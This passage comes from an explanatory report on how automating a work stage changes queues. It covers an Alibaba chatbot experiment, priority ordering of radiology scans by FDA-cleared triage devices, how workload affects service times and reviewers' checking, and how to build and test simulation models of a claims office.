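These examples cover profit and staffing, but they can't show what happens to waiting times because customers who find every agent busy do not queue in this part of the model. The model also assumes that the chance of an expert being free does not depend on how many cases the chatbot passes on, whereas in a real service, passing on more cases would make experts busier. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) does count the congestion that each case passed to a person adds to the human queue.

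AI can also assist with the cases that people keep. *Joint Service Depth and Priority Design in Queueing Systems* (Elmachtoub, Kanoria and Tan, 2026) cites recent models of how human–AI interaction affects congestion, including work by Legros and de Véricourt. Bartolucci and Vivo's test for checked drafts, that the human time saved must outweigh any added irregularity, should apply here too.

Replacing a human gatekeeper with software may also steady the flow of referrals. Freeman, Savva and Scholtes (2017), in *Gatekeepers at work*, studied midwives, who care for mothers themselves and call in specialists when needed. When midwives had more patients each, they referred a larger share of them, so referrals rose by more than the increase in patients alone would explain. Software with a fixed referral rule would pass on only the increase due to patient numbers.

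### A field experiment at Alibaba

In August 2024, the Chinese online retailer Alibaba tested a chatbot that handled some support chats under the supervision of human staff. Alibaba randomly chose which workers would have the chatbot. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed 680,676 chats from the two weeks before the launch and the 17 days after it. The company labelled every chat in both groups by whether it was suitable for the chatbot, and only 5.8% were.

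Suitable chats became 16.8% shorter on average for workers who had the chatbot. Some became much shorter, but most of the others took longer. The next table breaks the 11,069 chats that the chatbot started into groups, and compares each group with similar chats that people handled from beginning to end. Passing a chat from the chatbot to a person is called *escalation*.

| How the chat went | Share of chats | Change in duration |
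|---|---|---|
| The chatbot finished it alone | 35% | −65% |
| A worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | +10% |
| Software escalated it as too difficult | 44% | +19% |
| Software escalated it because the customer was frustrated or doubtful | 9% | +41% |

Duration runs from the start of a chat to its end, so it includes the chatbot's unsuccessful attempt and the time a worker, with about three chats open at once, spends on other customers. The increases in duration therefore don't measure extra human work. After a frustrated customer was escalated, workers replied more slowly and wrote fewer messages than in other escalated chats, so the longest chats may not have taken the most human effort.

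Wang and colleagues matched chats on twelve characteristics, including the type of issue. But a chat that the chatbot failed to resolve was probably harder than others of its type, and would have taken a person longer anyway. The 19% therefore probably overstates how much time a failed attempt adds. The overall saving of 16.8% doesn't have this problem, because it compares workers the company assigned at random.

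After chats that the chatbot finished alone, customers contacted Alibaba again about the same issue within a week at about the same rate as after chats with human agents. However, they rated the service 0.86 points lower on a five-point scale.

Wang and colleagues also looked at the chats unsuitable for the chatbot, which people still handled entirely. These became 1.8% shorter, and customers rated them slightly higher. The labels were the same in both groups, so a change in the mix of cases doesn't distort this comparison. Relieving workers of some chats seems to have helped them a little with the rest.

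The experiment is a weak test of what happens when the mix of chats reaching staff changes a lot. The chatbot finished about a third of the 5.8% of chats that were suitable, so it removed only about 2% of the total. A newer chatbot that resolved half of all chats would have a much larger effect on the average difficulty of the remaining chats, and perhaps on the staff who handled them.

### Changing the order of the queue

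Suppose one radiologist reads scans that arrive at random. Reading times are exponentially distributed and average 10 minutes, and the radiologist is busy 90% of the time. If scans are read in order of arrival, the average wait is 90 minutes. Now suppose software flags 10% of scans, which go ahead of all the others. The radiologist finishes the current scan before starting a flagged one.

A newly flagged scan waits for two things. The scan in progress has an average of 9 minutes left, counting zero when the radiologist is idle. Call this R. The scan also waits for any flagged scans that are already in the queue. If flagged scans wait W₁ on average and take up a share ρ₁ of the radiologist's time, the ones in the queue represent ρ₁ × W₁ minutes of reading, by Little's law. So W₁ = R + ρ₁ × W₁, which gives

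W₁ = R/(1 − ρ₁) = 9/0.91 = 9.9 minutes

An unflagged scan waits for everything already in the queue, and also for any flagged scans that arrive while it is waiting. The same reasoning gives

W₂ = R/((1 − ρ₁) × (1 − ρ)) = 9/(0.91 × 0.1) = 98.9 minutes

Both results are cases of a formula that Alan Cobham published in 1954, in what Elmachtoub and colleagues describe as one of the earliest papers on priority in waiting lines. With any number of priority classes, the average wait for class k is

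W = R/((1 − utilisation from classes above k) × (1 − utilisation from class k and above))

If the radiologist instead interrupts the current reading whenever a flagged scan arrives, flagged scans wait about 1 minute. Unflagged scans still wait 99 minutes before the radiologist opens them, and interruptions during the reading add about another minute.

Each flagged scan in the example gains 80 minutes, and each of the nine unflagged scans for every flagged one loses 8.9 minutes, which also comes to 80. The average over all scans remains 90 minutes. This follows from the *conservation law* that Leonard Kleinrock published in 1965:

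ρ₁ × W₁ + ρ₂ × W₂ + … = the same total for every order of service

The law applies when cases arrive at random, the worker never sits idle while cases are waiting and finishes each case before starting another, and the order doesn't depend on how long individual cases within a class will take. It holds because a radiologist gets through a minute of work every minute, whichever scan is on the screen, so the total amount of work waiting is the same in any order.

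Priority shortens a case's wait less when more cases have it. In the next table, the radiologist is always 90% busy, and only the share of scans that the software flags changes.

| Scans flagged | Wait for flagged scans (minutes) | Wait for other scans (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90 |
| 10% | 10 | 99 |
| 30% | 12 | 123 |
| 50% | 16 | 164 |
| 90% | 47 | 474 |

If the automated stage flags half of the scans, those scans still have a short wait, but the other half wait nearly three hours. If it flags 90%, the other 10% wait almost eight hours.

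### When sorting changes the average wait

Kleinrock's law weights each class by its share of the work, not by its number of cases. If classes take different amounts of time, the order in which they are served can change the average wait per case. Suppose the 100 support cases from the first example go to a desk with no chatbot, staffed around the clock by one person at a time. The desk is busy 76% of the time.

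| Order of service | Wait for 5-minute cases | Wait for 20-minute cases | Average wait per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Short cases first | 8 | 33 | 18 |
| Long cases first | 58 | 14 | 40 |

Putting short cases first cuts the average wait by almost a third, because a short case adds little to the wait of a long one behind it. Putting long cases first raises the average by more than half. Software that moves the most serious cases to the front may also raise the average if serious cases take longer. That can be the right choice when delay does more harm in serious cases, but it will look like a failure if judged by the average wait.

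A standard rule for ordering cases is to divide the harm from a minute's delay by the expected service time and serve the cases with the highest result first. Elmachtoub and colleagues show that a different order can be best when the service can also choose how long to spend on each job. If most customers are patient, it can be best to serve them quickly and put them ahead of the people who mind waiting more.

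### When the software flags the wrong cases

Flags are useful only if they pick out the right cases. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased scans that the software flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy scans that it leaves unflagged. In Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) use these measures to calculate the size of the priority class:

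share flagged = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

If 10% of scans show the disease, and the software flags 90% of those and clears 90% of the rest, it flags 18% of all scans, and half of the flagged scans are healthy. When a radiologist who is busy 90% of the time reads flagged scans first, those scans wait an average of 11 minutes and the others wait 107. The average wait for patients with the disease falls from 90 minutes to 20. But the software misses one in ten of these patients, and they wait an average of 17 minutes longer than they would without the software.

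The benefit also depends heavily on how busy the radiologist is. At a utilisation of 0.5, the same software would reduce the average wait for diseased patients from 10 minutes to 6. Thompson and colleagues likewise find that such devices save the most time in busy hospitals with few radiologists.

### Several devices in one brain-scan queue

The FDA has cleared more than 87 AI devices that move urgent medical images up the queue. Most of the devices look for a single condition, but a hospital may use several at once, and its patients may have urgent conditions that none of them detects. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) at the FDA built a model called multi-QuCAD to estimate which patients wait less and which wait longer. They combined priority formulas with a simulation that puts each patient in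 two queues at once, one in order of arrival and the other sorted by the devices.

Their main example has one radiologist and three causes of stroke. A *large vessel occlusion* is a blockage in a major artery of the brain. A *subdural hemorrhage* is bleeding under the brain's outer covering, and a *subarachnoid hemorrhage* is bleeding in the space closer to the brain. One device checks blood vessel scans for blocked arteries, and another checks ordinary brain scans for subdural bleeding. No device checks for subarachnoid bleeding, even though it is ranked as more urgent than subdural bleeding in the example.

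The devices have the average accuracy of FDA-cleared products, with sensitivity and specificity of 92% and 91% for blocked arteries, and 94% and 93% for bleeding. Every scan takes an average of 30 minutes to read. Mastrianni and colleagues present most of their results as graphs, so the table uses Cobham's formula to show the average wait in minutes when the radiologist is busy 80% of the time and does not interrupt readings.

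| Condition | No devices | Blocked-artery device only | Both devices, equal priority | Both devices, blocked arteries first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked artery | 120 | 33 | 38 | 34 |
| Subdural bleeding | 120 | 126 | 37 | 38 |
| Subarachnoid bleeding | 120 | 126 | 139 | 140 |

Patients with either targeted condition wait about 80 minutes less when the hospital uses both devices. Patients with subarachnoid bleeding, which neither device targets, wait about 20 minutes longer than they would with no devices, and most of that delay comes from adding the second device. Ranking the two targeted conditions changes little for these patients, because almost all of them are behind both groups whichever is read first. If the radiologist interrupts readings for flagged scans, the savings and delays are about 25% larger. Mastrianni and colleagues found the same ratio in their simulations.

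An evaluation that followed only patients with the two targeted conditions would miss the delay. It would show that adding the second device saved patients with subdural bleeding nearly an hour and a half, while those with blocked arteries waited about 5 minutes longer.

A more sensitive blocked-artery device catches more real cases but also flags more healthy scans. In the version with only that device, the time saved for patients with blocked arteries is greatest when the device wrongly flags about 20% of scans without a blocked artery. At that setting, patients with subdural bleeding are delayed by less than about 15 minutes. If the device flags still more scans, healthy ones crowd the priority queue. The time saved for patients with blocked arteries then shrinks, and the delay for those with subdural bleeding grows to about 50 minutes.

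A false positive can also help a patient with a condition that no device targets. The subdural device examines the same scans that show subarachnoid bleeding, and it flags some of them by mistake. As the device becomes less selective, it moves more of these patients to the front, until on average they wait less than they would without any devices. It then shortens waits less for patients with subdural bleeding. A more accurate device can therefore be worse for some urgent patients.

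Hospitals can also limit how long unflagged scans wait. *When AI Is Not Enough* adds such limits to a model of an AI-sorted radiology queue, so that even patients the AI marked as negative are seen within a set time. By the conservation law, any waiting these patients avoid must fall on other patients unless the hospital adds capacity or reads scans faster.

Several of the inputs to multi-QuCAD's brain-scan example are guesses or simplifications. Mastrianni and colleagues found no data on how common the two types of scan are, so they assumed a split of 30% to 70%. For the subdural device's accuracy, they used an average for devices that detect any kind of bleeding in the brain. They modelled a single radiologist to show the largest likely savings and delays, and a department with several radiologists would probably see smaller ones. The formulas and the simulation mostly agree to within 10%,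 but this shows only that the calculations are consistent. An earlier version for one device and one disease has been compared with hospital data. Nobody has yet done this for the version with several devices, partly because hospitals would need to identify every condition in the queue and record when each scan arrived and was opened.

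## Do people work faster, or check less, when the queue grows?

People can do both, and you often can't tell which they are doing from the number of jobs they finish per hour. The formulas so far assume that a review takes the same average time whether two drafts are waiting or forty. In *Load Effect on Service Times*, Delasay, Ingolfsson and colleagues (2018) reviewed studies of toll booths, hospitals, banks, restaurants and call centres, and identified 25 ways load can change how long a job takes. Some make service faster and others slower, so the researchers argue against looking for one typical response.

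They split the time a job takes into three parts:

service time = amount of work ÷ speed + delays during service

If the average review drops from 8 minutes to 6, the reviewer may be working a third faster, may have dropped a quarter of the checks, or may have stopped pausing to answer messages. The queue shortens by the same amount in each case, but dropping checks is the most likely to let errors through.

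### How a change of pace affects the queue

Suppose the reviewer in the claims office averages 8 minutes per draft when four or fewer drafts are at the review stage, including the one under review. When there are more than four, a reviewer who speeds up averages 7 minutes, and one who tires or loses track averages 9. The table gives the average number of minutes a draft spends at the stage, assuming random arrivals and exponentially distributed review times.

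| Drafts per hour | Always 8 minutes | Speeds up to 7 | Slows down to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40 | 28 | 81 |
| 7 | 120 | 44 | grows without limit |
| 8 | grows without limit | 112 | grows without limit |

A one-minute change in pace has a large effect because it happens when the queue is long. At 8 drafts an hour, the faster pace keeps the queue stable.

When 7 drafts arrive an hour, the reviewer who slows down as the queue grows can keep up while it is short, because they finish 7.5 an hour. When it is long, they finish only 6.7 and fall further behind. The office may run smoothly for a while, but each time the queue passes four drafts, there is about a 5% chance that it never comes back down unless someone helps.

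Planners who overlook these changes can make poor staffing decisions. Delasay Sorkhab (2014), in *Essays on Queueing Systems*, used a queueing model and simulation to show that staffing can become unstable or swing back and forth. This could happen if a manager adds people when a tired team works slowly, then removes them when the rested team speeds up.

### Short bursts of work

In laboratory experiments that Schultz and colleagues published in 1998, people worked in series with little room for unfinished work between them, and each could see how much work was waiting on either side. According to Delasay and colleagues, workers sped up when they were holding up the person before them or leaving the person after them with nothing to do. A later experiment by Schultz and colleagues found that when people ran out of work and had an unplanned break, they worked more slowly for a while afterward.

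Being seen seems to affect whether people speed up when the queue grows. In one study that Delasay and colleagues reviewed, slow supermarket cashiers sped up when customers were backed up and faster cashiers could see them. In another, a supermarket merged its separate lines into one, and cashiers then took longer per customer as the line grew, probably because no particular cashier was responsible for it. Automating the drafting stage may similarly weaken the pressure on reviewers, because a slow reviewer no longer holds up a colleague at that stage.

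Restaurant staff speed up at some workloads and slow down at others. In *When Does the Devil Make Work?*, Tan and Netessine (2014) analysed records from a restaurant chain, measuring workload by the number of tables or diners each waiter had at once, and performance by sales and meal length. Managers schedule more waiters when they expect more diners, so simply comparing busy and quiet shifts would be misleading. Tan and Netessine therefore used the chain's introduction of scheduling software, along with workload from earlier periods, to isolate changes in workload that did not come from that evening's demand.

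As workload rose from a low level, waiters tried harder to sell, so each waiter's hourly sales rose and meals took longer. Past a certain workload, they cut back on selling and served people faster. A reviewer with time to spare might likewise check each draft more closely as work picks up, and start to hurry only when the workload gets higher still.

*Past the Point of Speeding Up* (Berry Jaeker and Tucker, 2017) found two turning points in two years of data from 203 California hospitals. Patients' stays lengthened as the hospitals filled, then shortened past the first turning point as staff discharged people early. Above 93% occupancy, stays lengthened again, possibly because the hospitals had run out of patients who could go home early. Similarly, a team that handled one surge by dropping optional work may have no more of it to drop in a larger surge.

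### When the load lasts

*The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety* (Kc and Terwiesch, 2009) most clearly separates short from sustained load. Kc and Terwiesch studied two jobs at a large US teaching hospital. Staff who move patients between departments can't leave the job half done, while staff in heart and chest surgery have more say over how long a patient stays.

For each job, they estimated the effect of the current load and of *overwork*, meaning how far load had recently exceeded its usual level. They adjusted for the route, equipment and transporter in the first study, and for age, illness and type of operation in the second.

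| | Patient transport | Heart and chest surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | About 17,000 trips | 2,740 patients, 2003–2006 |
| Average time | 13 minutes | 13 days |
| Average load | 76% of transporters busy | 78% of beds full |
| Effect of current load | 20% more load, 3% less time | 10% more load, about 20% less time |
| Effect of overwork | 0.9% more time after 4 hours at 10 points above normal | 2% more time after a week at 1 point above normal |

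Overwork can cancel nearly all of the speed-up in surgery. Kc and Terwiesch estimate that when 86% of beds are full, instead of the average 78%, a patient who arrives after a normal week has a stay about 18% shorter than usual. If the unit was just as full for the whole week before, the stay is only about 2% shorter. A forecast based on how staff handle a busy afternoon would therefore greatly overestimate the speed-up over a busy month.

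The size of these estimates is less certain than their direction, because it depends on how the two effects are separated. In a related calculation without overwork, a 10% rise in load brought discharge forward by 0.7 days, compared with more than 2 days in the main estimate.

The two jobs also suggest that working faster accounts for little of the adjustment. Transporters, who had to complete every trip, worked about 3% faster. The change was much larger in surgery, where staff could choose to end a stay sooner, although a shorter stay need not mean less care. Delasay and colleagues cite a later study of intensive care that separated treatment time from the wait for a bed elsewhere in the hospital and found that only the wait got shorter under load.

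Long shifts affect call-centre agents in several ways. In one study, agents' calls became longer the more calls they had taken since their last long break. In another, agents completed requests faster later in a shift, probably because they were learning. In a third, some overworked agents hung up on customers within ten seconds to get a rest, which would have made their average call time look good.

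Faster drafting alone mostly gives reviewers short bursts of work, while extra submissions or previously hidden demand can overload them for weeks. Reviewers might absorb the bursts by working a little faster, but the hospital results suggest that they would slow down again during a longer overload.

Switching between tasks can slow people down even when they aren't tired. In one office study that Delasay and colleagues describe, workers took up to 25 minutes on average to get back into an interrupted task. Radiologists took about twice as long to read a case immediately after a break. Reviewers who also repair old errors and take escalated cases may lose time this way, and will likely switch more often as work piles up.

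### A rule for deciding what to check

Reviewers can also decide, draft by draft, whether to check at all. Bartolucci and Vivo work out the best policy in *Queue & AI*, using the same team whose missed errors return as repairs. After a glance at a draft, the reviewer judges that it contains an error with probability π. An hour of review costs θ, the cost of the delay it causes for other work in the queue. A missed error costs K. Review removes the remaining risk at a rate κ, so after r hours the risk is π × e^(−κr). The reviewer chooses r to minimise

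θ × r + K × π × e^(−κr)

At the start of a review, each extra hour reduces the expected loss at a rate of κ × K × π. Checking is worth starting only if this is more than θ, which means

π > θ/(κK)

Above that threshold, the reviewer continues until further checking would cost more than it saves. The review time is then

r = (1/κ) × ln(π ÷ threshold)

Every reviewed draft leaves with a remaining risk equal to the threshold. A higher threshold therefore lets more drafts through unchecked and lowers the standard for those the reviewer does check.

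The penalty for delay, θ, depends on the queue. Longer reviews lengthen the queue, which raises θ and makes shorter reviews worthwhile. Bartolucci and Vivo solve for a value of θ that the resulting reviews would reproduce. There can be more than one such value, so the same team could in principle settle into a careful routine with a short queue or a hurried one with a long queue. Bartolucci and Vivo report the least congested solution.

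In their example, 0.75 drafts arrive per hour, κ is 2 per hour, and K is 2. With a moderate mix of drafts, θ is 0.426 and the threshold is 0.426/4, or 0.106. When risky drafts become more common, θ rises to 1.316 and the threshold to 0.329. The next table applies the rule to four drafts.

| Perceived risk of an error | Review time, threshold 0.106 | Remaining risk | Review time, threshold 0.329 | Remaining risk |
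|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 10% | none | 10% |
| 30% | 31 minutes | 11% | none | 30% |
| 60% | 52 minutes | 11% | 18 minutes | 33% |
| 80% | 60 minutes | 11% | 27 minutes | 33% |

The same draft, with a 30% chance of an error, gets half an hour of checking in the first case and none in the second, because other drafts now need more of the reviewer's time.

In the model, the share of all drafts with an error before review rises from about 40% to 69%, yet average review time falls from 32 minutes to 21. The share with an error after review rises from 9% to 32%, and the average wait rises from 45 minutes to 106. If the reviewer had kept the old threshold, only about 11% of the riskier drafts would have gone out with an error, but the average wait would have been about 170 minutes. The higher threshold therefore cuts the average wait by about an hour but roughly triples the share of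 drafts that go out with an error.

The arrival rate is the same in both cases, so the example shows only the effect of harder work. More arrivals should also raise the threshold, but Bartolucci and Vivo note that this is not guaranteed, because the reviewer's own adjustments change the load. The worst case is a busy period that also brings riskier drafts, such as the end of a financial quarter.

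### When a long queue is no reason to check less

The rule assumes that K stays the same as the queue grows. This makes sense if a missed error mainly harms a customer. But if the same team has to repair the error, the repair also delays other work, and that delay does more harm when the queue is long.

Suppose repair time is the only cost of a missed error, and a repair takes R hours on average. Then K is θ × R, and the threshold becomes

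θ/(κ × θ × R) = 1/(κR)

If we ignore the added irregularity from long repairs, the cost of delay cancels out, because each skipped check saves time now but adds repair work later. The team should therefore check just as carefully in a busy week as in a quiet one. With the example's figures of 2 for κ and 1.5 hours for a repair, the threshold would be one-third at any level of congestion.

If missed errors cause both harm outside the team and repair work, the threshold still rises with congestion, but never above 1/(κR). So the argument for checking less in a busy period is strongest when errors mostly cause harm outside the team, which is also when a manager has the most reason to object. The argument also holds to some extent if repairs can wait for a quieter time.

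Another assumption is that reviewers take full account of the harm from delays and missed errors. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of drafts completed would probably check less than the rule recommends. One who takes the blame for every error might check more, even as the queue grows.

### Complacency as another explanation

*Automation complacency* means relying on a system so much that one stops checking it properly. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of good drafts may expect the next one to be fine and miss an error they would have caught in a colleague's work. This reviewer trusts the system too much, whereas the reviewer in Bartolucci and Vivo's account knows the risk and accepts it because checking would delay other work.

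Both explanations predict less checking when the queue is long, so a fall in checking during a busy month is consistent with either. Bartolucci and Vivo cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey for the observation that complacency gets worse under load.

A third explanation is that people may check less when they bear less of the loss from errors. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models physicians who can either confirm an AI diagnosis in 5 minutes or make their own in 10. Xiao assumes that confirmed AI diagnoses are right 90% of the time and physicians' own diagnoses 95%. Physicians compare the effort they save by confirming with their share of the expected loss from the extra errors. With the assumed costs, they choose to confirm whenever they bear up to 60% of the loss.

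In this model, the queue does not affect whether physicians confirm AI diagnoses or make their own, but it does affect the platform that employs them. With 50 patients an hour, the platform needs at least five physicians if they confirm AI diagnoses and nine if they make their own. Long waits and high wages therefore give the platform a reason to keep physicians' liability low enough that they choose quick confirmation.

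An experiment could help separate the three explanations by planting known errors in drafts and randomly varying how many drafts reviewers receive. When few drafts arrive, delay does little harm, so a reviewer following Bartolucci and Vivo's rule would check almost everything. A complacent reviewer would still skim, and so would a physician in Xiao's model who bears little of the loss. Making reviewers more responsible for errors should lead that physician to check more, but it might change a complacent reviewer's behaviour much less, because someone who does not expect an error has little reason to look for one.

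The experiment could also ask reviewers to estimate how likely each draft is to contain an error before they decide whether to check it. If they are following the rule, about 20% of the drafts they rate at 20% should contain an error, and they should skip the drafts they rate as safest. If they are complacent, their estimates will be too low. Without these estimates, a drop in checking after a long run of good drafts wouldn't show whether reviewers had become complacent, because a careful reviewer would also check less after learning that the software had become more reliable.

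### Has less checking led to more missed errors?

There is good evidence that people drop some tasks under load. Delasay and colleagues describe bank staff who spent less time on each order when busy, apparently by skipping steps such as paperwork. They also describe emergency departments where patients with minor problems had fewer tests when the waiting room was full. But two other studies looked for a drop in diagnostic effort under load and did not find one.

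The effect on quality is harder to establish. In Kc and Terwiesch's surgical study, 6.8% of patients died in hospital. Overwork of 10 percentage points was associated with an in-hospital death rate about 2.2 points higher, though that much overwork was uncommon. Current load had no detectable effect on deaths in hospital. Leaving a day early was associated with 14% higher odds of dying in the next 30 days, but fewer than 1% of patients died in that period, so the increase was less than one death per thousand patients.

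Kc and Terwiesch adjusted for standard measures of surgical risk, but the unit may still have received sicker patients in its busiest weeks. They also could not observe which checks the staff skipped. Their results are better grounds for worrying about prolonged overload than for concluding that reduced checking causes missed errors.

Some of the harm may be incomplete records. Powell, Savin and Savva (2012), in *Physician Workload and Hospital Reimbursement*, found that overworked physicians in a trauma department brought in less revenue per patient, a loss that average treatment times would not show. Hurried documentation is a plausible reason, because the hospital's payment depended partly on the severity of each case as recorded.

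The closest evidence on automated output is the growth in silent approvals at the software company with the doubling target. Reviewers may have been saving limited time for the riskiest changes, or they may have come to trust the AI. The company's revert rate did not rise, but it doesn't measure how many errors reviewers missed. To find out, the company would have needed to recheck a random sample of approved changes.

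## How is a queueing model of planned automation built?

Some of the effects described so far counteract others, and their sizes vary from office to office. An office therefore needs a model with its own figures to predict how automation would change its queues. The usual approach is to model the current process, then change the stage that the office plans to automate.

### Reproducing the present queue

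The modeller first maps the stages and the routes jobs take between them, including the share of jobs on each route. Most of the figures can come from an *event log*, the record that office software keeps of what happened to each job and when. *Automated Discovery of Business Process Simulation Models from Event Logs* (2019) presents Simod, a program that draws the map from the log and then adds arrival rates and processing times. *Business Process Simulation* (2024) extends Simod to staff who are available only some of the time or work on several jobs at once.

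*Business Process Simulation with Differentiated Resources* (2022) warns that a job may have arrived before its first recorded activity. If a claim sits in a mailbox for two days before anyone registers it, a model that takes arrival times from the log will leave out those two days of waiting.

The point from which a wait is measured can decide whether a change looks worthwhile. Lim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MedProSim*, simulated outpatient clinics at a Korean university hospital. One change to a doctor's appointments cut the average wait by 41.5% when they counted only delays under the clinic's control, but by 1.4% when they counted from the patient's arrival, which includes the extra time patients waited because they came early.

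Service times are harder to extract, since many logs record only when each job was finished. The gaps between finishing times overstate service times when they include idle time. In the hour of reviewing described at the start of this report, the six drafts were finished at minutes 8, 22, 27, 37, 49 and 58. The gaps average 10 minutes, but the reviews averaged 8. With 6 drafts arriving an hour, using the gaps as service times would make the modeled reviewer busy 100% of the time and the queue grow without limit.

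The length of each review can be calculated from the arrival and finishing times. A review starts when the draft arrives or when the previous review ends, whichever is later. Subtracting this start time from the finishing time gives reviews of 8, 14, 5, 6, 9 and 6 minutes, which are the true figures. The calculation works for one person who takes jobs in order and does nothing else. With several people, the log also has to record who did each job. Any time spent on breaks or other duties will be counted as review time.

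Lim and colleagues' software corrects mistakes in the logs, such as a consultation that starts before the patient checks in, and filters out unusually long consultations. Filtering makes sense when someone left a form open overnight, but a real three-hour job belongs in the model because rare long jobs cause much of the waiting.

The model also needs the number of people on duty in each hour. *Business Process Simulation with Differentiated Resources* found that simulations matched the original logs more closely when each worker had their own speed and working hours. Its method detects only patterns that repeat weekly, so a modeller would have to add a month-end rush by hand.

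Before changing anything, the modeller checks that the simulated queue resembles the real one. Lim and colleagues aimed for an error below 10%. On one day, the observed and simulated average waits were both 12.0 minutes. But they checked only three days, which they chose because each clearly showed a particular cause of delay. A stricter check would fit the model to some weeks of the log and test it on others. Even a model that passes this check can be wrong about the new process, because the old log contains no automated drafts.

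### What to measure in a pilot

The figures missing from the log have to come from a trial of the automation. The table lists the main ones.

| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Processing time | Record the machine's start and finish times for every case, including stalls |
| Share of cases handled | Count the cases it completes, and time the ones it leaves to people |
| Error rate | Have an expert fully check a random sample of output before the usual review |
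| Review time | Record when reviewers open and close each draft, and subtract interruptions |
| Escape rate | Recheck a random sample of approved work, or plant known errors |
| Repair time | Link each repair to the case that caused it, and record the time people spend on it |
| Outages | Record how often the machine stops and how long each stop lasts |
| Induced demand | Compare the growth in arrivals with that at a similar office without the automation |

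If 20% of drafts contain an error and reviewers catch three-quarters of them, the escape rate is 5% of all cases. Ordinary records can't show this rate, because they leave out errors nobody has noticed yet.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) addresses the same problem for AI agents whose actions need a person's approval. It recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and checking the quality of a sample of reviews. It also describes a test in which reviewers receive proposals containing serious mistakes, which the system blocks before they take effect, whether or not the reviewer notices the mistakes. For cases that the machine hands over, it suggests measuring how long a person takes to respond and then to gain proper control of the case.

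A pilot can give misleading figures even if the office measures everything in the table. Reviewers in a small trial may have short queues and plenty of time, so they may check more carefully than they will later. A one-week trial may also miss half of the repairs that a month would reveal, as in the public code projects. Induced demand is the hardest to measure in a pilot, because people will not send in more claims until they know claims have become easier to make. The software company with the doubling target took ten months to reach it. Until an office has data on induced demand, it can run the model with several assumed growth rates.

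### When a formula is enough

A formula is enough for a first estimate if jobs arrive at a steady rate, the same number of people are always on duty, and they take jobs in order of arrival. The office needs only the arrival rate, the average service time and the two measures of irregularity. The formula also shows immediately whether the planned process is stable, which is worth knowing before writing a program.

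*Discrete-event simulation* is a computer model that follows individual jobs from one event to the next. It is needed when arrivals change during the day, people work shifts, or a full queue turns jobs away. Priorities and rework each have formulas, as earlier sections showed, but no simple formula covers an office that has both and a lunchtime rush.

How long the queue takes to settle helps decide whether the arrival rate is steady enough. For one worker with random arrivals and exponential service times, the effect of the starting conditions fades over a period of roughly

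s/(1 − √ρ)²

With 5 claims an hour and 8-minute reviews, the queue takes about 4 hours to settle toward its long-run average, so a formula for that average will be a poor guide to an office whose arrival rate changes every hour.

Formulas remain useful for checking a simulation. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) simulated a team of eight developers whose changes pass through review, automatic tests and scheduled releases. With two reviewers, the simulated waits for review were 16–33% shorter than a queueing approximation for multiple workers predicted, but rose with utilisation in the same way. Some difference was to be expected because the approximation assumes that changes arrive independently, which they do not when a few developers each finish one change before starting the next.

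### A simulation of the claims office

The program below simulates the claims office with one reviewer and either one drafter or one machine. Errors the reviewer misses come back to the reviewer later as repairs.

```
set the clock to 0, with both queues empty and both stages free
schedule the first arrival

repeat until the clock reaches the end of the run:
    take the earliest event off the schedule
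    set the clock to the time of that event

    if a claim arrives:
        record its arrival time
        put it at the back of the drafting queue
        schedule the next arrival

    if a draft is finished:
        mark the drafting stage as free
        put the draft at the back of the review queue

    if a review is finished:
        mark the reviewer as free
        record the claim's finishing time
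        if an error escaped, schedule its return as a repair

    if a repair comes back:
        put it at the back of the review queue

    if a repair is finished:
        mark the reviewer as free

    if drafting is free and its queue is not empty:
        take the first claim and mark drafting as busy
        schedule the finish at clock + drafting time

    if the reviewer is free and the review queue is not empty:
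        take the first job and record how long it waited
        mark the reviewer as busy
        schedule the finish at clock + review or repair time

drop the warm-up period and average the remaining waits
```

The simulation's clock jumps from event to event, so quiet hours take no computing time. To replace a human drafter with software, the modeller changes only the drafting times. The modeller adds shifts and outages as events that make a stage unavailable and then available again. To include priorities, the modeller has the reviewer take the most urgent job instead of the first in the queue.

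The program needs a random time for each arrival gap, draft, review and repair. To draw an exponential time, it picks a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates −mean × ln(U). If the average review takes 8 minutes and U is 0.3, this review takes 9.6 minutes. The program can instead pick a time at random from the office's log. This keeps the real shape of the distribution but can never produce a job longer than the longest on record, so a short log will probably understate the worst delays.

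A small example with known answers is a good first test. Given the five claims from the earlier table comparing drafting times, with 1-minute drafts and no errors, the program should reproduce the finishing times in that table, the last of which is minute 41.

### Warm-up and repeated runs

A simulation that starts with empty queues gives waits that are too short at first. If the aim is a long-run average, the modeller discards the results from this *warm-up period*. Lecture slides by Gallien (2002) explain Welch's method, a common way to choose the period's length. The modeller runs the simulation several times, averages the results across runs at each point in time, and smooths the resulting curve with a moving average. The warm-up ends where the curve levels off.

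A simulation of an office that clears its queue every evening needs no warm-up period, because the office's real days also start with an empty queue. If the office has an existing backlog, the simulation should start with that backlog.

Each run also gives a slightly different answer, so the modeller repeats it with new random numbers. Law (2023), in *Design and Analysis of Simulation Experiments Using Three Simple Statistical Formulas*, states that repeated runs, with the warm-up removed where necessary, can deal with most problems in analysing simulation results. Suppose ten runs of 6,000 claims each give an average wait of 16.4 minutes, and the ten averages have a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes. The 95% *confidence interval*, a range that would contain the model's true average in about 95% of such experiments, is

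16.4 ± 2.26 × 1.5/√10

or 15.3 to 17.5 minutes. The 2.26 comes from a standard statistical table for ten runs.

The individual waits in a run are correlated. When one claim waits a long time, so does the next, because both are behind the same slow review. At a utilisation of two-thirds, with exponential reviews, 1,000 successive waits carry about as much information as 38 independent ones. A confidence interval calculated as if the waits were independent would be about five times too narrow.

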